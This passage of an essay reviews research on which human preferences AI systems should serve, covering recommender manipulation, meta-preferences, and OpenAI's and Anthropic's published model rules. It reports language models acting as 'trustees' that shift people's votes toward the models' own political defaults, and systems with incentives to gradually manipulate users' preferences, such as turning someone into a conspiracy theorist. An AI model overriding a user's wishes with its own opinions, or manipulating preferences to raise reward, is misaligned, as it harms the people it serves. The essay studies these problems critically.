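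For example, a model might score a yes vote on a fuel tax at 40, 45, 55, 60, 65 and 70, and a no vote at 60, 55, 50, 45, 40 and 35. With α at 1, yes wins by 335 to 285. With α at 0.3, no wins by about 83 to 61. As with the weight on flagged choices, someone has to choose α, and that choice can reverse the result.

On contested policies, the trustee votes that gave most weight to the long term moved towards each model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its default 63 percent of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83 percent when it acted as a trustee. For Claude Sonnet, agreement rose from 57 to 72 percent. Average support for increasing immigration to the United States rose from 59 to 92 percent. Defaults on contested policies tended to be liberal, and the shift was especially pronounced for Republican and low-income profiles.

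Fulay and colleagues also tested subjects on which experts mostly agree, such as vaccination, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. The trustee votes on these subjects moved towards the experts' views. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues see this as a benefit to weigh against the bias. But every model's default already matched the experts on these subjects, so the benefit and the bias may both be shifts towards the model's default. Such a trustee is useful where the model is right, but users can't easily tell where that is.

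The study used imaginary voters and models that are now old. It also could not show whether any vote would have been good for the person, because the only estimates of that came from the models. It still gives reason to be wary of corrected preferences, because a system that claims to serve a poor Republican's deeper interests may be choosing his vote based on its own opinions.

### Asking which preferences people endorse

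Developers can avoid some of these problems by asking people to judge their own preferences, which applies Frankfurt's test and, more generally, the test of a person's own standards. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only these judgments can separate welcome changes in taste from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, and would miss out on that welcome change if a recommender were designed never to alter anyone's tastes.

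One proposal is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a person and ask them before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell people what it has inferred about them. A user who learns that the system has inferred that she loves 1970s musicals can say that she watched them only with her father, and the system can treat those evenings as an exception.

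The second proposal seems much easier than the first. Hardly any system could accurately predict how a video will change someone's tastes, and people would soon tire of answering. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a recommender might change a user's meta-preferences first, as the silver badges changed the gambler's, and then get consent for everything else.

The wording of the request matters too. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the numbers were equivalent. It concludes that asking for a preference partly creates it. A gambler might say yes to "Would you like help keeping more of your money?" and no to "Should we limit your betting?", and a company that profits from betting would have a reason to ask the second question.

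Even a perfectly worded question wouldn't protect the woman with anorexia, since she endorses her wish to be thin.

### How far ahead a user has to look

Most recommenders don't ask users what they want, so people try to express their better judgement by skipping things, which is hard to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a platform that is designed to benefit its users but observes only their engagement. Users can spend a long time on this platform and get little out of it, and the platform can keep increasing engagement until they suddenly quit.

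*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) takes the perspective of the same kind of user and calculates what it would take for her to steer an algorithm that only maximises engagement. In this model, her reflective side decides whether to start watching a video, and her impulsive side decides how long she continues. Everyone watches tempting videos for longer than useful ones. She gets more from the useful ones, but other users really do prefer the tempting ones, and the algorithm doesn't know at first which kind of user she is.

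Say a useful video is worth 10 to her and a tempting one 8. If she watches whatever comes up, she gets 8 each time. If she refuses a tempting video, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm learns what kind of user she is and offers useful videos from then on. Refusing pays only if she cares enough about what comes later. Shirali measures this by her horizon, roughly how many steps ahead she takes into account. When she has no easier way to influence the algorithm, her horizon must exceed

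r(useful) / (r(useful) − r(tempting))

which here is 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 steps. If the tempting video were worth 9, she would need to look 10 steps ahead. A person with a shorter horizon goes on watching the tempting videos, so in effect the algorithm trains her.

A button for showing disinterest reduces the user's burden, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. Suppose each click lowers the user's utility by 1 and tempting videos keep her watching twice as long as useful ones. She can click whenever a tempting video appears and still watch nearly half of them, because the click gives the algorithm information that her viewing doesn't. The necessary horizon drops from 5 steps to 3.5.

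Shirali makes two generous assumptions: that people know what each video is worth to them, and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves. The model also treats what a person's reflective side wants as her true interest. This suits somebody who wastes her evenings on clips she doesn't value. It doesn't suit the gambler, because the model leaves only the decision to open the app to his reflective side, and he already opens it against his better judgement. Nor does it suit the woman with anorexia, who would use a button to get rid of the recipes, a choice the model would treat as her true interest.

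### Judging changes from before the influence

A designer who distrusts what people say they want after a system has influenced them can judge the system by what they wanted earlier. This applies the tests for manipulation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this approach and several others mathematically. It models a person's reward function as dependent on her state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The designer therefore has to choose which of the person's possible reward functions should evaluate each action.

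In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Seeing one is worth −100 to him, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that would be worth 100. Suppose showing him nothing is worth 0 in either state. If a system adds up his reactions as they happen, showing him one theory a day for three days scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so by that measure it should convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement implicitly add up reactions this way. A system that scores everything by his final preferences would convert him even if it had only one day, because he would already be a conspiracy theorist when he rated the result. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this, since people rate an answer after reading it.

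If the system instead uses Bob's original preferences throughout, it leaves him alone. Most people would want that result, but it depends on what those preferences were. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, it will keep him that way and pull him back if he begins to lose interest.

In another of the paper's examples, adapted from Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. With some encouragement from his assistant, he would become one and hate it. By the standard of his original ambition, the assistant should keep encouraging him forever, however miserable he is. So using a person's earlier preferences doesn't even guarantee that a system will leave those preferences alone.

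One can try to allow for ordinary growth by using the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This gives a plausible result for the gambler, whose bets then don't count as a benefit to him, but somebody again has to judge what his life would have been like without the app. Ashton and Franklin criticise an earlier method that defined the natural development of a person's tastes as whatever would follow from random recommendations, which is an odd definition of natural. The rule also gives a system no credit for improving on what would have happened anyway. The woman who wants no schooling would have gone on not wanting it, so a tutoring program that got her interested would not count as having benefited her.

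Her case also shows why the mathematics can't settle the matter. Suppose the first lesson is worth −100 to her and every later one is worth 100, because she comes to love learning. Bob's numbers are the same. Many people would call the lessons a benefit and the conspiracy theories a harm, but the difference is in what the numbers represent. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story so that the influence seems desirable.

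There is also no safe length of time for a system to plan over. Planning only one step ahead removes the incentive to cultivate a betting habit, but such a system may still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Planning further ahead takes that loss into account, but also makes slow manipulation worthwhile. If changing somebody reduces reward by 500 once and then adds 1 a day, the change produces a net gain after 500 days. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person with two possible reward functions. If the change is permanent and leads to any lasting improvement in average reward, a system that adds up reactions as they happen and plans far enough ahead has an incentive to cause it.

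### Influence or inaction

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or forbids too much. Their most careful proposal is to let a system act only if every reward function the person might come to have rates the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

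This protects Bob, because his original self would object to the conspiracy theories. The system could still show him football results if both versions of him enjoyed them. But if the two versions disagree about every option, the system may have to do nothing. The man who fears poison might, once he had recovered, be grateful to have been told the truth about his pill. But his present self would resent being told, so the assistant would have to say nothing, and he would stay ill.

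Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can build systems that help only when the help is unambiguous, and risk systems that hardly do anything, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting that wrong. The eight objectives don't exhaust the possibilities, and the examples are deliberately tiny. But the examples assume that the designer knows every reward function and exactly how the system's actions change them, so learning more about people wouldn't remove the difficulty. The formalism doesn't let people say explicitly which changes they would accept. Adding that might help, but it would bring back the problems of asking people.

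A system may not need a perfect rule for selecting which preferences to learn, since people manage to help each other without one. A good teacher changes her pupils constantly and seldom needs a theory of whether their preferences before or after the change should count. But pupils can complain to their parents, other teachers and the school, and those checks may be missing when a chatbot talks to a million people, each of them alone.

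### Staying uncertain and asking for help

A system could also use several tests of what a person's interests are instead of committing to one. It would assign each test a probability of being correct, act when the tests agree, and ask when they don't. This approach is attractive because the tests disagree most about the hardest cases, which are the ones a person ought to look at.

Whether asking helps depends on the question. Suppose an assistant thinks a man is equally likely to be refusing a pill because he has a delusion about poison or because he is tired of treatment. It asks whether he would like to drop the subject. If nine in ten people of either kind would say yes, his yes leaves the two explanations equally likely. The assistant would learn much more by asking whether he would take a pill he knew to be harmless. So a system needs some idea of how people in each condition would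 answer before it can learn anything from their answers.

If the man's answers don't help, the assistant can ask somebody else. His doctor may know more, but contacting her would reveal what he thought was a private conversation, and she would also find it hard to assess his capacity. Waiting also favours one outcome, because he stays off the medicine in the meantime. For most decisions, a system has no time to consult anybody. A video feed may make several hundred choices for one person in an evening, so it needs a default for when it is unsure, and most of its choices will depend on that default.

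A model that is confident for bad reasons won't ask, as in the case of Wright's frightened patient. The bias towards its own opinions that Fulay and colleagues found could be one such reason.

### What two developers tell their models to do

The companies that make chatbots have already published some rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, Claude should care about users' long-term well-being as well as their immediate wishes, and should avoid flattering people or encouraging them to depend on it when that isn't good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude needn't teach programming to somebody who just wants a piece of code. The document also describes paternalism and moralising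 as disrespectful.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which has a similar aim, states that the assistant shouldn't agree with everything. It may politely push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. The October 2025 version adds that when users show signs of delusion or mania, the assistant should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing the false belief.

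Both documents therefore reject giving people whatever they approve of, but neither comes close to letting the model overrule them. They differ mostly in method. Anthropic's document relies heavily on the model's judgement about what a person would endorse, which is close to the informed-preference test. OpenAI divides its rules into some that nobody can override in conversation and defaults that users or developers can change. Changeable defaults are a practical way to respect meta-preferences, because someone who wants harsher criticism can ask for it. However, a rule against confirming delusions would work poorly as a changeable default, because the people who most need it would be the most likely to switch it off.

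Neither approach defines a person's long-term interests exactly, and perhaps no short document could. Edelman and colleagues object to specifying values this way because, when a text has no agreed structure, the language model has to supply the meaning. Findings by Fulay and colleagues suggest that a model may supply its own political leanings, though the evidence is indirect because their models were instructed to estimate long-term utility, not to follow either company's document. Still, a model that used its own politics to interpret "long-term interests" would be following the instruction as well as it could.

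### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should align each system with standards that suit its social role, rather than look for the right set of preferences. A person's preferences change and conflict from one setting to another, and different people's preferences are even harder to combine. They propose that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate its standards. Their norms for a good assistant are one case of this proposal, and a narrow tool would follow the norms of its task.

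In many human jobs, norms settle most of what a worker should do without any judgment about which of a customer's preferences are really his own. A pharmacist checks the dose, warns her customer about drinking, answers his questions honestly and refuses to sell him a dangerous quantity of sleeping pills. If he says the tablets are poison, she tells him that they aren't and perhaps calls his doctor, but she doesn't hide them in his food.

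Norms reduce how much a system has to work out about each user. An assistant with a rule against confirming dangerous medical falsehoods can apply it to a deluded man and to someone who misread a label, without diagnosing either. Such an assistant also needs less private information than a system that tries to work out whether a preference came from an unjust childhood.

The people who write the norms still have to decide which preferences count. A rule against helping anybody fast for more than three days would treat someone with anorexia and someone fasting for religious reasons alike. An exception for religion would mean deciding that one reason for fasting deserves more respect than another. Similarly, letting betting apps send free bets to people who have just lost gives weight to a preference for betting that the app produced, while banning the practice discounts that preference.

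Negotiation doesn't remove the problem, because not every demand made in a negotiation deserves the same weight. For example, betting companies have a stake in the rules for betting apps, and the man who wants his rivals to go untreated has an opinion about how a medical assistant should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour contractualist methods, which look for principles that people with different values could agree on. Those methods would probably exclude the man's demand because it denies other people's standing, which amounts to applying the egalitarian test to arguments over the rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could consistently accept this, since part of their complaint about preferences is that a theory of rational choice can't determine which ones are acceptable. They want people to make that judgement openly.

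Moving the judgement from the system to public norms has advantages. The norms apply to every user, opponents can read them before being affected, and nobody has to accept a machine's private opinion that their wishes aren't their own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends publication on similar grounds, saying that people need to be able to question how an AI treats them. At present, though, companies write the norms, and everyone else can only comment on them. OpenAI also says it has revised its rules as it learned more about what users prefer. If using ChatGPT partly shapes those preferences, the preferences that the norms were meant to govern may be influencing the norms.

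A fairer negotiation would include the people whose preferences are in doubt, but some of them would argue for the wrong rules. For example, the woman who wants no schooling has a stake in the rules for a tutoring assistant, and she might ask for an assistant that leaves girls like her alone.
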